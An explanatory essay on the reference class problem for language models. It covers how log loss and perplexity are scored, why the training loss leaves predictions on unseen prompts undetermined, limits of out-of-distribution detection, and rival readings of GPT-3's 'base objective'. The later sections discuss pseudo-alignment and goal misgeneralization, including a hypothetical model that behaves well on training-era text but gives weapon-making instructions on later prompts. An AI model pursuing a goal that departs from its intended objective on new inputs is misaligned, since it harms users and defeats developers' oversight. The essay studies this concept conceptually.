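# Which reference class fixes a language model's objective outside its training data

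## How a language model is scored and what a reference class is

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) traces this definition to Claude Shannon's work of 1948. The chatbots and software agents of the 2020s start from the same kind of predictor, but a much larger one. Developers score the predictor on one collection of text while they train it, and people then use it on text outside that collection. Whether a prediction on the new text is good depends on which group of past cases bears on a case nobody has seen before, which is an old problem in the philosophy of probability.

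### Scoring a prediction

The text a model receives is the prompt, and the text that follows it is the continuation. Models handle text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. OpenAI's *gpt oss*, the published description of a family of downloadable models, lists a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. At every step, such a model gives each token in the vocabulary a probability, and these probabilities sum to 1. Nearly all of the probability should go to "France" after "Paris is the capital of", but it should be divided among many continuations after "She opened the door and saw".

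The usual measure of how well a language model does in training is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually followed. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The loss is zero when the model gives the right continuation a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. It does not depend on how the model divided the remaining probability among continuations that did not occur.

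In a longer continuation, the tokens' probabilities multiply, so their penalties add. A model that gives 0.5 to the first token and then 0.1 to the second has given 0.05 to the pair, for a total penalty of 0.69 + 2.30, or about 3.00. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, of which a large model has billions, to reduce the total penalty over all the text in the collection. Researchers often report the result as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss. An average loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, the same as for a choice between two equally likely tokens, and an average loss of 2.30 gives a perplexity of 10. OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki notes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the two measures are equivalent.

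A model minimizes its average log loss by matching frequencies. Suppose the same prompt appears a hundred times in the data, and the same word comes next in seventy of those cases. If the model must give that word the same probability every time, its average loss is lowest when that probability is 0.7. A frequency is always relative to some collection of cases, and a single occurrence of the prompt, followed by a single word, cannot show that 0.7 was the right probability.

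### Three bodies of text

People easily confuse the text a model was scored on, the text this sample supposedly represents, and the text the model is given once it is in use.

The training data is the finite set of texts on which the model was scored. It is large (OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models on a text-only dataset of trillions of tokens) but definite, and every prompt in it has a recorded continuation.

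The source distribution is the wider process from which the training data is assumed to have come. In Wagner and Abend's formal account, the data are samples from an unknown distribution, the model minimises its total log loss on those samples, and an ideal model would recover the distribution. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) starts with a given distribution over token sequences and measures a model by the distance between that distribution and the one the model generates. This is sound mathematically, but in practice a developer has only a very large collection of files, which several different processes could have produced: everything on the public web up to a certain date, the web after a particular set of filters, or written English in general. These processes can assign similar probabilities to the files in the collection but different probabilities to a text outside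 it, so naming the source distribution already involves a choice.

In use, a language model also receives texts from outside its training data, such as a customer's question, half a legal contract, or code for a product that did not exist when training ended. Some of these closely resemble the training data, while others resemble nothing in it.

A language model's loss depends on the text used to measure it. Developers do test models on text they kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examines the losses that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. It finds that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The 13 figures are comparable because OpenAI measured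 all of them on one fixed set of text from its own codebase, so they show how well each model predicts that code. A test set of court judgments or Swahili verse would have given other figures, quite possibly with a different trend.

A source distribution of text also differs from the facts that the text describes. Wagner and Abend cite an earlier finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention the colour of a yellow one. This is wrong about bananas, but it may be quite accurate as a prediction of what people write when they do name a banana's colour. Similarly, writers may report heads more or less often than a biased coin lands heads, and log loss on written reports pulls a model towards the frequency in the reports.

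Today's assistants receive more training after this predictive stage. Developers typically first train the model on examples of instructions with helpful responses, still using log loss, and then adjust it to produce responses that score well with a second model, which is built from human judgements of which answers are better. The objective in that last step is a reward for the whole answer, and a model optimized for the reward alone would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring response. Pachocki describes the later methods as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. But the difficulty about new inputs already arises at the predictive stage, which is the best place to start because the objective looks most definite there, with a formula and a dataset that together yield a number.

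### John Smith's chance of living to 61

The nineteenth-century English logician John Venn illustrated the difficulty with a fifty-year-old man called John Smith. Suppose eight in ten men of fifty live another eleven years. If we start from that group, we can expect about eight in ten of its members to reach 61. Venn then reversed the problem by starting with John Smith, who walks into an office where a clerk has to find the right group for him.

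Smith is a man, an Englishman and a tuberculosis patient, and he has a trade, a home town and many other attributes. Each attribute puts him in a class with its own death rate, and examining Smith more closely will not show which class is the right one. People usually pick "men of his age" out of habit, without noticing that they have made a choice.

Venn thought the trouble fairly mild when the classes are nested, as Englishmen are within men and men within animals. The figures for the wider classes fit the case less closely. The trouble is much worse when the classes only partly overlap. In Venn's invented example, nine in ten Englishmen who go to live in Madeira are harmed by it, while nine in ten consumptives who go there benefit. A consumptive Englishman can't tell from these figures whether to go, because both could be true whether nearly all consumptive Englishmen died in Madeira or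 nearly all recovered. The natural remedy is to collect separate figures for consumptive Englishmen, if enough of them have gone there. But Smith also belongs to narrower classes, and each attribute the clerk adds leaves fewer records.

Venn also noticed a problem that bears directly on language models. The frequency for a class depends on the mix of its members, so a correctly compiled figure can become inaccurate when the mix changes. An insurance office could price Smith's stay in Madeira from the table for Englishmen and be accurate on average over many customers, as long as the usual proportion of its English customers were consumptive. Once consumptive Englishmen discovered that they could get better terms by presenting themselves as consumptives, they would leave the English pool, and the table would no longer be accurate for those who remained.

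The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who held that probabilities are frequencies, gave the standard statement of the reference class problem in 1949. To find the probability of a single future event, he wrote, one must first place the event in a suitable reference class, the group of cases whose frequencies will give its probability. But "an individual thing or event may be incorporated in many reference classes" (quoted in Höltgen, 2026, *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*), and these give different probabilities. Reichenbach also had a rule for choosing among the classes, but it is hard to defend.

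Höltgen, drawing on the philosopher Alan Hájek, separates two versions of the reference class problem. The metaphysical version is a problem for anyone who believes that Smith has one true probability of reaching 61, since the classes he belongs to give many different probabilities and nothing identifies one of them as his. The epistemic version is about which class someone ought to use. Giving up the belief in a single true probability resolves the metaphysical version but not the epistemic one, because the insurance office still has to choose a class to quote Smith a premium.

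Hájek suggested that a frequentist could at least give the probability that Smith lives to 61, given that he is a consumptive Englishman aged 50. Höltgen replies that even this does not fix a number, because different mortality tables may cover the same description and give different ratios. Höltgen concludes that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem", because different methods of prediction are accurate over different sets of cases, and one should pick a method expected to be accurate over the cases one cares about. This seems right for an insurer with a known clientele. But somebody still has to choose which cases matter, and nobody has done so for a prompt unlike anything in the training data.

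### A prompt in John Smith's position

Suppose a model's training data ends in 2026, and a user gives it the first half of a newspaper report about an election, dated March 2031. What should the model predict next? Like Smith, the prompt belongs to several classes at once. It is a news report about an election, and in such reports the next sentence is often a dull one about turnout. It is also a text dated later than anything in the training data. Training texts with future dates are mostly fiction and forecasts, where something more dramatic tends to happen. Finally, it is a text that someone has typed into a language model, perhaps to see what the model will do.

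The choice of reference class can change which of two models scores better. In a made-up example, the word "turnout" comes next in half the cases in the first class and in a tenth of the cases in the second. One model gives the word a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.1. To keep the sums short, the scoring looks only at whether "turnout" or something else follows.

| Probability given to "turnout" | Average log loss if it follows in half the cases | Average log loss if it follows in a tenth of the cases |
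|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 1.20 | 0.33 |

The first model predicts better if the prompt counts as news, and the second predicts better by a good margin if it counts as fiction. Both columns use the same scoring formula, so the formula doesn't determine which model predicts better.

*Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) describes two ways to account for why a word early in a document, such as "bar", still affects which words are likely much later. Words may influence each other over long distances, or each document may have a hidden context, so that the same preceding words lead to different next-word probabilities in different contexts. Under the second account, a prompt that does not reveal its context has no single set of next-word probabilities until someone specifies how common each context is, which requires specifying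 a population of documents.

Whatever class the clerk puts Smith in, he will either reach 61 or not, and the office will know eleven years later. A text in the training data also has a known outcome, its recorded continuation, and the model is scored on the probability it gave that continuation. But no one was going to write the second half of the user's election report. There may be no continuation that "in fact followed", and so nothing from which to compute the log loss. Any score for the model on that prompt has to come from a rule about what *would* have followed, and such a rule depends on a class of texts.

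This puzzle matters in AI safety as well as statistics, because AI safety researchers rely on two concepts that seem to need an answer. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "base objective" for the criterion by which a training process selects one model over another. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) analyses misgeneralization, which is competent behaviour on new inputs that departs from the objective the model was meant to learn. To observe such a departure, one apparently has to know what the objective requires on the new input, which is why Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI risk, asked what the base objective of OpenAI's GPT-3 was.

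Can anyone choose the reference class for an unfamiliar prompt without the choice being arbitrary? If the objective has no agreed value on that prompt, does it still make sense to call the model's behavior there misgeneralization?

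## What the training loss settles and what it leaves open

Training lowers the log loss averaged over prompts. For some prompts, a single prediction minimizes this average, but for others the average is the same whatever the model predicts.

### The average loss as a sum over prompts

Each token in a text continues the prompt formed by everything before it, so a document of a thousand tokens contains about a thousand predictions. Suppose we sort all the predictions in a collection by prompt. Let *w*(*x*) be the weight of prompt *x*, meaning the share of all the predictions that start from it. Let *p*(*y* | *x*) be the share of those cases in which *y* came next, and let *q*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the model gives to *y*. The average loss is then

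*L*(*q*) = Σ *w*(*x*) · *E*(*x*), summed over all prompts *x*,

where *E*(*x*) is the expected log loss at prompt *x*:

*E*(*x*) = −Σ *p*(*y* | *x*) · log *q*(*y* | *x*), summed over all continuations *y*.

The data fix the weights and the frequencies, so training can lower *L* only by changing *q*. A model that copies the frequencies has an expected loss of −Σ *p* log *p* at that prompt. Any other model has a higher loss, by Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It can't be negative. The logarithm of a number never exceeds the number minus one, so Σ *p* log(*q*/*p*) is at most Σ (*q* − *p*), which is at most zero because each set of probabilities sums to 1. The divergence is zero only when *q* equals *p* for every continuation, so the conditional frequencies are the only best prediction at any prompt with positive weight.

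A prompt that never occurs in the training data has weight zero in the loss, so every prediction for it is equally good by that measure. The model also has no conditional frequency to match. That frequency is the number of times *y* followed *x* divided by the number of times *x* occurred, which is zero divided by zero for an absent prompt. Hájek has used this gap to argue against defining conditional probability as a ratio.

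In a toy case, the data consist of a hundred short texts. Each contains one of two prompts and ends in "on" or "off". A third prompt never occurs.

| Prompt | Number of texts | Texts ending in "on" | Model A's probability for "on" | Model B's probability for "on" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The kettle is" | 60 | 48 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| "The radio is" | 40 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "The reactor is" | 0 | none | 0.9 | 0.1 |

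The expected loss is 0.50 on the kettle prompt and 0.69 on the radio prompt, so both models have an average loss of 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.69, or about 0.58. No model can do better on these data. Model A predicts with near certainty that the reactor is on, and Model B that it is off, but a million more texts about kettles and radios would not distinguish them. If one prediction in a hundred concerned the reactor, and "on" always came next, Model A's average loss would be 0.022 lower than Model B's. At one prediction in a million, the gap would be 0.0000022.

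In the toy case, a model can set its prediction for each prompt separately. A real model computes all its predictions from the same internal numbers, so training on kettles and radios will also change its prediction about reactors. The direction of that change depends on the architecture and the training procedure, but the loss does not favour one direction over another.

Which model has the lowest loss depends on which collection supplies the weights. In the training data, nearly every long prompt occurs once, so its continuation has a conditional frequency of 1. The model with the lowest possible training loss would therefore recite its training data word for word. Developers want a model that also predicts new text of the same kind, so they care about the sum with weights from the source distribution. That sum gives positive weight to many prompts missing from the training data, and so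 determines a best prediction for each of them, but only once someone has specified the source distribution.

### Different models with the same test loss

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that autoregressive models, which build up the probability of a text token by token, are "inherently non-identifiable", meaning that even unlimited data from the source distribution would not single out one model. If the source gives some prompts a probability of zero, two models can match it perfectly and still complete those prompts differently. Reizinger and colleagues call this a well-known result in statistics and set out to show that it matters in practice.

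In their main experiment, they trained a Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, on an invented language. Each sentence is a run of *a*'s followed by an equally long run of *b*'s, such as "ab", "aabb" or "aaabbb". The first rule of the language is that the numbers of *a*'s and *b*'s must match, and the second is that an *a* may never follow a *b*. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it has probability zero. But adding "bb" would still satisfy the first rule, because there would then be three of each letter.

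A perfect model of this language gives another *a* zero probability after "ab". The loss therefore determines the prediction at the step where the prompt breaks the rule, but not what should come after "abaa". Even so, the trained model completed eight-letter rule-breaking prompts so that the numbers of *a*s and *b*s matched 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 training runs, while the untrained model never did. Reizinger and colleagues then trained two more models with an extra term in the loss, one using helpful examples and the other misleading ones. All three models reached the same minimal test loss but differed widely in how often they kept the numbers equal. The test loss therefore doesn't explain the 43.7%, which Reizinger and colleagues attribute to the model's inductive biases, the tendencies its design and training give it.

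Reizinger and colleagues knew which prompts had probability zero because they had written the grammar. Nobody has a grammar for the public web, and one could object that ordinary text has no impossible strings, only rare ones, since someone could type any string by accident. If every string has some positive probability, the best model is unique. The researchers accept this, but they show that near-perfect models can still differ in important ways.

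Their example is in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt, such as a list of English words with their French translations. Earlier researchers had proved that a model learns this way if it exactly matches text from a certain mixture of random processes and the prompt contains enough examples. Reizinger and colleagues construct a second distribution that agrees with the first almost everywhere. But on a few sequences that end in a prompt of this kind, they swap the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely answers, so that the second distribution favours the wrong one. Longer prompts are rarer, so with long enough prompts the swap adds less to the average loss than any chosen threshold. This is like Models A and B with a weight of one in a million instead of zero. The proof shows that such a distribution exists, but not that training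 would lead to it. Language models do learn from examples in their prompts, but a low average loss is not enough to explain why.

Two models can agree on every prompt and still respond differently to the same additional training. Reizinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which other researchers embedded a small Transformer in a larger one so that it computed exactly the same predictions. With further training, the larger network tended towards a different solution with the same loss, and after fine-tuning on a new task the accuracies differed by 10%.

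Later work extends both the experiment and the theory. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) applies the same test to formal languages that combine several rules. The model trains on strings that obey all the rules, then completes prompts that break some of them. The paper calls a unique minimum of the test loss an unrealistic assumption for language models. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) looks for conditions that would restore uniqueness. It considers models whose prediction for a prompt is an average over altered versions of that prompt. Under certain assumptions, it proves that if two such models agree on every prompt in a given set, they must also agree on neighbouring prompts. This guarantee depends on restricting which models are allowed and what counts as a neighbour. Without those restrictions, an equally good model could make different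 predictions for the neighbouring prompts.

Reizinger and colleagues also suggest that non-identifiability can be useful. If the prediction objective only partly describes what people want from a model, helpful inductive biases can steer training towards a better model among those with the same loss. That seems right, but we then need a standard other than the loss to judge which biases are helpful.

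### One text and an average over many

A model can be scored on text it has never seen, because any existing text has a real continuation at every position, and the calculation needs nothing else. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". It works the same way whether or not the model has seen that sentence before. Likewise, OpenAI could score its models on its own held-out code because programmers had actually written that code.

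The loss on one text is weak evidence of how well a model predicts. Suppose a new text begins "The kettle is" and continues with "off". A model that gave "on" its correct frequency of 0.8 and "off" 0.2 has a loss of 1.61, while a badly wrong model that gave "on" 0.3 and "off" 0.7 has a loss of only 0.36. Over many texts about kettles, the better model has the lower average loss. So we need an average to judge the model's predictions and not its luck, and someone has to choose which texts to average over.

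The mix of text in a test can decide which model has the lower loss. Suppose one model has an average loss of 0.5 on code and 2.0 on court judgments, and another has 0.7 and 1.6. The first has the lower overall loss if code makes up more than two-thirds of the test, and otherwise the second does at least as well. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) point out in *Paloma* that researchers usually report perplexity on a single body of held-out text, even though it mixes many kinds of language. Their benchmark measures a model's fit to 546 domains.

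The choice of texts sometimes matters less than expected. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov examined how fast the benchmark scores of downloadable reasoning models rise over time when the perplexity of the underlying predictor stays the same. They rose about half as fast as the scores of the best such models, whether perplexity was measured on code, web text or miscellaneous pretraining data. This is decent evidence that the trend does not depend on one kind of text. But developers train on all three kinds in bulk, so the result is little evidence about prompts unlike any of them.

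The average loss per token also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If a passage has a total penalty of 30 and the tokenizer cuts it into 30 tokens, the loss per token is 1.0. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary might cut the same passage into 25 tokens, which raises the loss per token to 1.2 even if the model gives the passage the same probability. A blog post, Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), notes a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If so, the nearly flat stretch in OpenAI's figures from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 could hide some real improvement. The post also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement, though the blogger doubts this. It adds that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out code is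 small.

These details matter in practice because Pachocki wants AI companies to use perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded with the pretraining loss curve of Anthropic, a rival developer, and called loss "an excellent research tool" but said it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A company can follow its own progress on any set of texts, as long as it keeps the set and the method of counting the same. A limit that binds several companies needs a set of texts they all agree on. They can solve this problem by negotiating over existing texts.

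The unfinished election report from March 2031, by contrast, has no next sentence to look up. A developer could hire a journalist to write the second half and compute the loss on that, but a novelist or the user who typed the first half would have written a different one. By choosing a writer, the developer chooses a class of texts. Hiring a hundred journalists would give frequencies as well as a single outcome, but only for what hired journalists write.

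### What "outside the training data" can mean

Researchers often say that a model behaves unpredictably on inputs that are "out of distribution". The phrase is clear for an image classifier: if it was trained on photographs of dog breeds, a photograph of a cat is out of distribution. It is harder to find an equivalent example for a language model. Every prompt consists of tokens the model has seen before, and people who have debated the question online have had trouble finding ordinary language that is clearly out of distribution. For example, someone could invent a word for a pink, noisy, corrugated glass object and ask what happens if it is dropped in the living room. That question is almost certainly new, but a model will sensibly answer that the object probably breaks.

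The example is puzzling because "outside the training data" has at least three meanings. The simplest is that the exact string never occurred there, which a search of the files could establish. Most long prompts are new in this sense, and changing a comma can be enough to make one new. If a writer has about ten plausible choices for each token, there are 10²⁰ plausible strings of twenty tokens. A collection of ten trillion tokens has room for at most 10¹³ of them, or one in ten million. Language models would be useless if they failed on every string they had not seen, so this kind of novelty is no reason to expect failure.

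Alternatively, the phrase can mean that the string has zero probability under the source distribution, like "abaa" in the invented language. In that case, the loss does not constrain what the model predicts after the string. But whether a string has zero probability depends on what we take the source to be. If the source is everything that newspapers printed before 2027, a report dated March 2031 has zero probability, or close to it if misprints count. If the source is anything a person might type, the report has a small positive probability, and so does the word "transom" repeated 1,700 times. The training data is compatible with both sources.

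Finally, people often mean that the string came from another source, for instance that a customer typed it into a chat window while the training data came from websites. This difference in origin may not be visible in the string itself. Suppose that on the web the words "Dear John" mostly open farewell letters, but in a plumber's correspondence they mostly open invoices. The prompt is the same string in both places, and it may occur thousands of times in the training data. The loss then does determine a best prediction, the web frequency, but that prediction is a poor one for the plumber. The plumber's letters count as a different source only if the original source was defined to exclude them. If the developer had described it as "English correspondence and other writing", the letters would have been an underrepresented part of it.

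A prompt can be a new string and still be ordinary under the source distribution, as the question about the glass object probably is, and a string that is not new can come from a new source. Some participants in the online debate prefer to call a prompt out of distribution when it is unusual in a way that might lead to an unreasonable answer, as with contrived moral thought experiments. This is closer to what people worry about, but calling a prompt unusual still requires a group of usual prompts for comparison, and calling an answer unreasonable requires a standard that the loss does not supply.

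### Detecting unfamiliar prompts by their probability

A language model assigns a probability to the prompt as well as to the continuation, so a developer could try to avoid naming a source by treating any prompt with a very low probability as out of distribution. This is somewhat circular, because the model's own probabilities then define which prompts count as unfamiliar, but it could still provide a useful warning.

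Researchers have tried using models of image distributions to detect outliers, but models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, failed to flag pictures from another collection, SVHN. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that learning the distribution perfectly would not remove the problem.

Their argument depends on the difference between a probability and a density, which is probability per unit of length, area or volume. Suppose a machine cuts square tiles whose sides are spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre. Measured by side length, every tile size has the same density, 1. Measured by area, a tile with a side of 0.1 metres has a density of 5, and one with a side of 0.9 metres has a density of about 0.56. The larger tile now looks nine times as unusual as the smaller one, although the tiles have not changed.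 In general, the new density equals the old one divided by the factor by which the new description stretches the space around that point.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that this freedom is nearly unlimited. Under mild conditions, one can redescribe the data without losing information so that each point has any positive density one chooses. One such redescription gives every point the same density, so that nothing stands out. If the data have at least two dimensions, one can make an ordinary point and an outlier swap densities even while keeping the overall distribution the same. They also give an example in which nobody has set out to fool the test. In an image almost entirely of near-black pixels, about one pixel in a thousand is white. Viewers would pick out the white pixels as odd, but the near-black pixels are spread over a thousand times as much of the colour space as the white ones, so both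 kinds have the same density. The test flags only a particular shade of dark grey.

Text consists of discrete symbols, so it has probabilities rather than densities, and relabelling the symbols does not change those probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their proof does not carry over directly, but they argue that a similar difficulty remains because someone has to decide which inputs count as the same. If a system treats "colour" and "color" as one word, their probabilities add up, and sentences containing either look more familiar. The choice of language, tokenization and the reduction of words to their dictionary forms have similar effects. These effects are more limited than those for densities, where any ranking is possible, but they can move a prompt across a fixed threshold.

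A low-probability alarm for text has another weakness, which is that it can miss suspicious inputs that are highly probable. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of a hundred tosses is a hundred heads. That sequence is about eleven million times as probable as any particular sequence with sixty heads and forty tails, but it would make us suspect a trick. Text that repeats one word may likewise get a high probability per token once the repetition is under way. A typicality test flags inputs whose average log probability is far from the source's average in either direction, so it would catch the hundred heads. For continuous data, however, Le Lan and Dinh show that this test depends just as much on how the data are described. If the data are redescribed so that every point has the same density, every input passes.

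Le Lan and Dinh see more promise in density ratios. A density ratio divides an input's density under the source distribution by its density under a background distribution, which represents where an unfamiliar input might come from. Redescribing the data changes both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. But someone has to specify the background. Le Lan and Dinh cite a parallel result that no test can beat random guessing at telling a given source from an unspecified outlier distribution. A background of random tokens would make the election report from 2031 look thoroughly familiar, because the report is in fluent English, while a background of novels set in the future could make it look unfamiliar.

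## Rival readings of the prediction objective

Kokotajlo asked his question about GPT-3 (released by OpenAI in 2020) while trying to picture an inner alignment failure, in which a trained model does not follow the objective its developers trained it on, called the base objective. Such a model would presumably do much worse on the base objective for some new prompts than it did in training. To recognise the failure, Kokotajlo needed to know what the base objective was on prompts GPT-3 had never seen, and he could think of four answers.

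### Four descriptions of one training run

The shortest reading of GPT-3's objective is to predict the next word. A second reading is to predict the next word assuming that the text is typical internet text from 2019. A third assumes instead that the text is a random sample from the dataset OpenAI put together, with each part weighted as OpenAI chose. A fourth limits that dataset to the text GPT-3 was trained on and adjusts the weights to match.

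The sampling weights matter because developers don't sample their collections evenly. GPT-3's collection held about 410 billion tokens of filtered web pages and about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. OpenAI gave Wikipedia 3% of the training mix, roughly five times its share of the collection. As a result, training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the web pages. The continuation of a page left out of training counts under the third answer but not under the fourth.

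Kokotajlo thought the third answer was better than the first two because it was closer to what OpenAI did. But the same reasoning favours the fourth, which is closer still. More faithful descriptions of the training run cover fewer prompts.

Suppose GPT-3 receives the opening of a newspaper article dated 3 March 2035, and that opening appears nowhere in its training data. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that 60% of the future-dated texts in the training data go on to describe a disaster, but only 10% of the newspaper articles do.

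| Probability given to a disaster | Expected log loss among future-dated texts | Expected log loss among newspaper articles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.876 |
| 0.35 | 0.802 | 0.493 |
| 0.1 | 1.424 | 0.325 |

A model that assigns a probability of 0.6 has the lowest possible loss if the prompt counts as a future-dated text. If the prompt counts as a newspaper article, the same model has a loss of 0.876, against a minimum of 0.325. A compromise prediction of 0.35 is best only if the two classes have equal weight, and someone would have to choose that weighting.

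"Predict the next word" gives no score here, unless a newspaper happens to print an article with this opening in 2035.

If the objective is to predict "typical 2019 internet text", future-dated texts seem to be the right reference class, because a 2019 web page with a date in 2035 had to be fiction, a forecast, a joke or a misprint. On this reading, 0.6 looks like a good prediction, though the result may not suit a user who wanted a newspaper article.

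Under the third and fourth answers, the prompt has zero weight, like the reactor prompt in the toy case. The data contain the 60% and the 10%, but neither answer includes an instruction to use one of them.

Kokotajlo's main worry follows from this. A pseudo-aligned model has learned a goal that agrees with the base objective on the training data but departs from it elsewhere. If the base objective is undefined outside that data, the model's goal cannot depart from it there. A model could predict the weather sensibly in every article up to 2019 and complete every later one with instructions for making a weapon, and it would still not be pseudo-aligned. The third and fourth answers therefore rule out pseudo-alignment by definition, without evidence from any model.

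### A training signal that never existed

In *All of StellaAthena's Comments + Replies*, a page of collected forum comments, StellaAthena, one of the designers of the Pythia language models, chooses the third answer. This leaves GPT-3's performance on other prompts undefined, which StellaAthena accepts as harmless. On this view, if a text was not in the dataset, there is no fact about what training signal GPT-3 received from it. We can discuss the signal it would have received, but "there is no answer to the question in the actual world".

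StellaAthena also thought the fourth answer was confused, because researchers already use "the GPT-3 training data" to mean the data that GPT-3 saw. Kokotajlo replied that he had meant this by the fourth answer. They had been describing the same thing in different words, but had not settled whether its consequences are a problem.

The reply is correct about the history of training. A training signal is an event in which a program computes a loss and adjusts the model's internal numbers, and that event never took place for a text outside the data. But if a pupil's exam did not include the sum 68 + 57, 5 would still be a wrong answer, because what makes a sum right does not depend on whether a teacher has marked it. If "base objective" means only the record of training scores, it does no harm that the record leaves out new prompts. Someone who worries about pseudo-alignment needs a standard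 that the training scores apply and that also covers unscored outputs, as arithmetic covers unmarked sums, and it isn't obvious that text prediction has one.

StellaAthena makes a related point in reply to a forum user who treated people's liking for ice cream as a sign that something went wrong in how they acquired their tastes. StellaAthena argues that everything outside the training distribution gets some value or other, so liking ice cream is not evidence of an error. The same goes for GPT-3, which will give some probability to a disaster in 2035 whatever happens, so we can't tell from the number alone that it is a mistake.

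People in the same discussion have also suggested no longer looking for one correct reading. Kokotajlo later proposed working with several at once, and Evan Hubinger, lead author of the paper that introduced "base objective", prefers to ask what kind of model the developers hope to get and why they expect to get it. But extending the training score to new prompts is worth trying before giving up on a single objective.

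### The signal the model would have received

StellaAthena's remark about the signal GPT-3 "would have" received suggests a fifth reading, in which the model's score on a new prompt is the one it would have had if the prompt had been in the training data. This reading covers every prompt and stays close to how training works.

But the 2035 opening, like the 2031 election report, has no continuation to score. The model that gives a disaster a probability of 0.6 would have a loss of 0.51 if a disaster followed and 0.92 if anything else did.

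Philosophers often evaluate a "would have" claim by finding the situation where its condition holds that is otherwise most similar to the actual one. GPT-3's data would have included this opening if a novelist had put it on a website in 2018. That is a small change to history, and it makes the prompt fiction. Alternatively, OpenAI might have run the same training in 2036, on a collection that included the previous year's newspapers. That is a bigger change, but it is the one that matters to a user who wants to know what newspapers will print. The best prediction is near 0.6 in the first case and near 0.1 in the second, if newspapers still write about disasters as often as they used to.

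Hájek attacked a similar use of "would have" in "Fifteen Arguments against Hypothetical Frequentism" (2009). Hypothetical frequentists hold that the probability of heads is the share of tosses that would land heads if someone tossed the coin infinitely often. Hájek objects that if a toss is a matter of chance, there is no fact about how an untossed coin would have landed, because it might have landed either way. The same problem arises for every toss in an imaginary infinite run.

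Hájek's argument is about what "probability" means, and applying it to a training objective goes beyond what he claimed. But an unwritten continuation seems much like an untossed coin, in that the next sentence might or might not have contained a disaster.

Someone defending the fifth reading could appeal to chances instead of outcomes. Perhaps there is no fact about how the coin would have landed, but it would have had a 50% chance of landing heads. A hypothetical frequentist can't say this, because they set out to explain chances by means of frequencies, but the fifth reading is only meant to define a score. The expected loss would then follow from the chance of each continuation. However, the coin's chance comes from a particular coin and way of tossing it. For the article, we would have to choose between the novelist and the newspaper before there was any process that could give each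 continuation a chance.

### The limit of infinite data

On a sixth reading, the correct prediction is the one that would minimise the loss given unlimited data. A 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, published by the AI safety company Conjecture, comes close to this reading. It describes the objective of this kind of training as "Bayes-optimal conditional inference over the prior of the training distribution". This means starting with the probabilities of all texts under that distribution, keeping only the texts that begin with the prompt, and predicting in proportion to the probabilities of those that remain. Some definitions of outer alignment also appeal to infinite data.

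This reading is attractive because it removes the zeros. If the distribution gives the 2035 opening any positive probability, an endless sample will contain it infinitely often, and the frequency of disasters after it will converge.

The frequency's limit depends on how we extend the sample. We could imagine endlessly many more writers like those who put text online up to 2019, with the same interests and the same ignorance of the future. The text after the opening would then mostly be invented, and the frequency might approach 0.6. Or we could imagine the collection continuing year after year until it includes the real newspapers of 2035, in which case the frequency might approach 0.1. Both extensions start from the same finite dataset, so we can't use the dataset to choose between them.

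Another of Hájek's arguments shows that even a fixed infinite set of cases need not have a single limiting frequency. If a coin alternates between heads and tails forever, the share of heads tends to one half. If we list the same tosses with two heads before each tail, it tends to two-thirds. Both lists contain every toss, because neither outcome ever runs out. Now suppose we have infinitely many future-dated stories and newspaper articles, with disasters in the usual 60% of stories and 10% of articles. Taking one of each in turn gives a limit of 35%, while taking nine articles for every story gives 15%. Developers make this choice when they set sampling weights, as OpenAI did when it gave Wikipedia five times its natural share.

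*Hypothetical frequencies as approximations* (Steeger, 2022) defends frequentism against Hájek's arguments. It accepts them as good reasons not to treat the infinite sequence as a thing in its own right, real or imaginary, but argues that frequentists can still use the limit as an approximate description of actual, finite frequencies.

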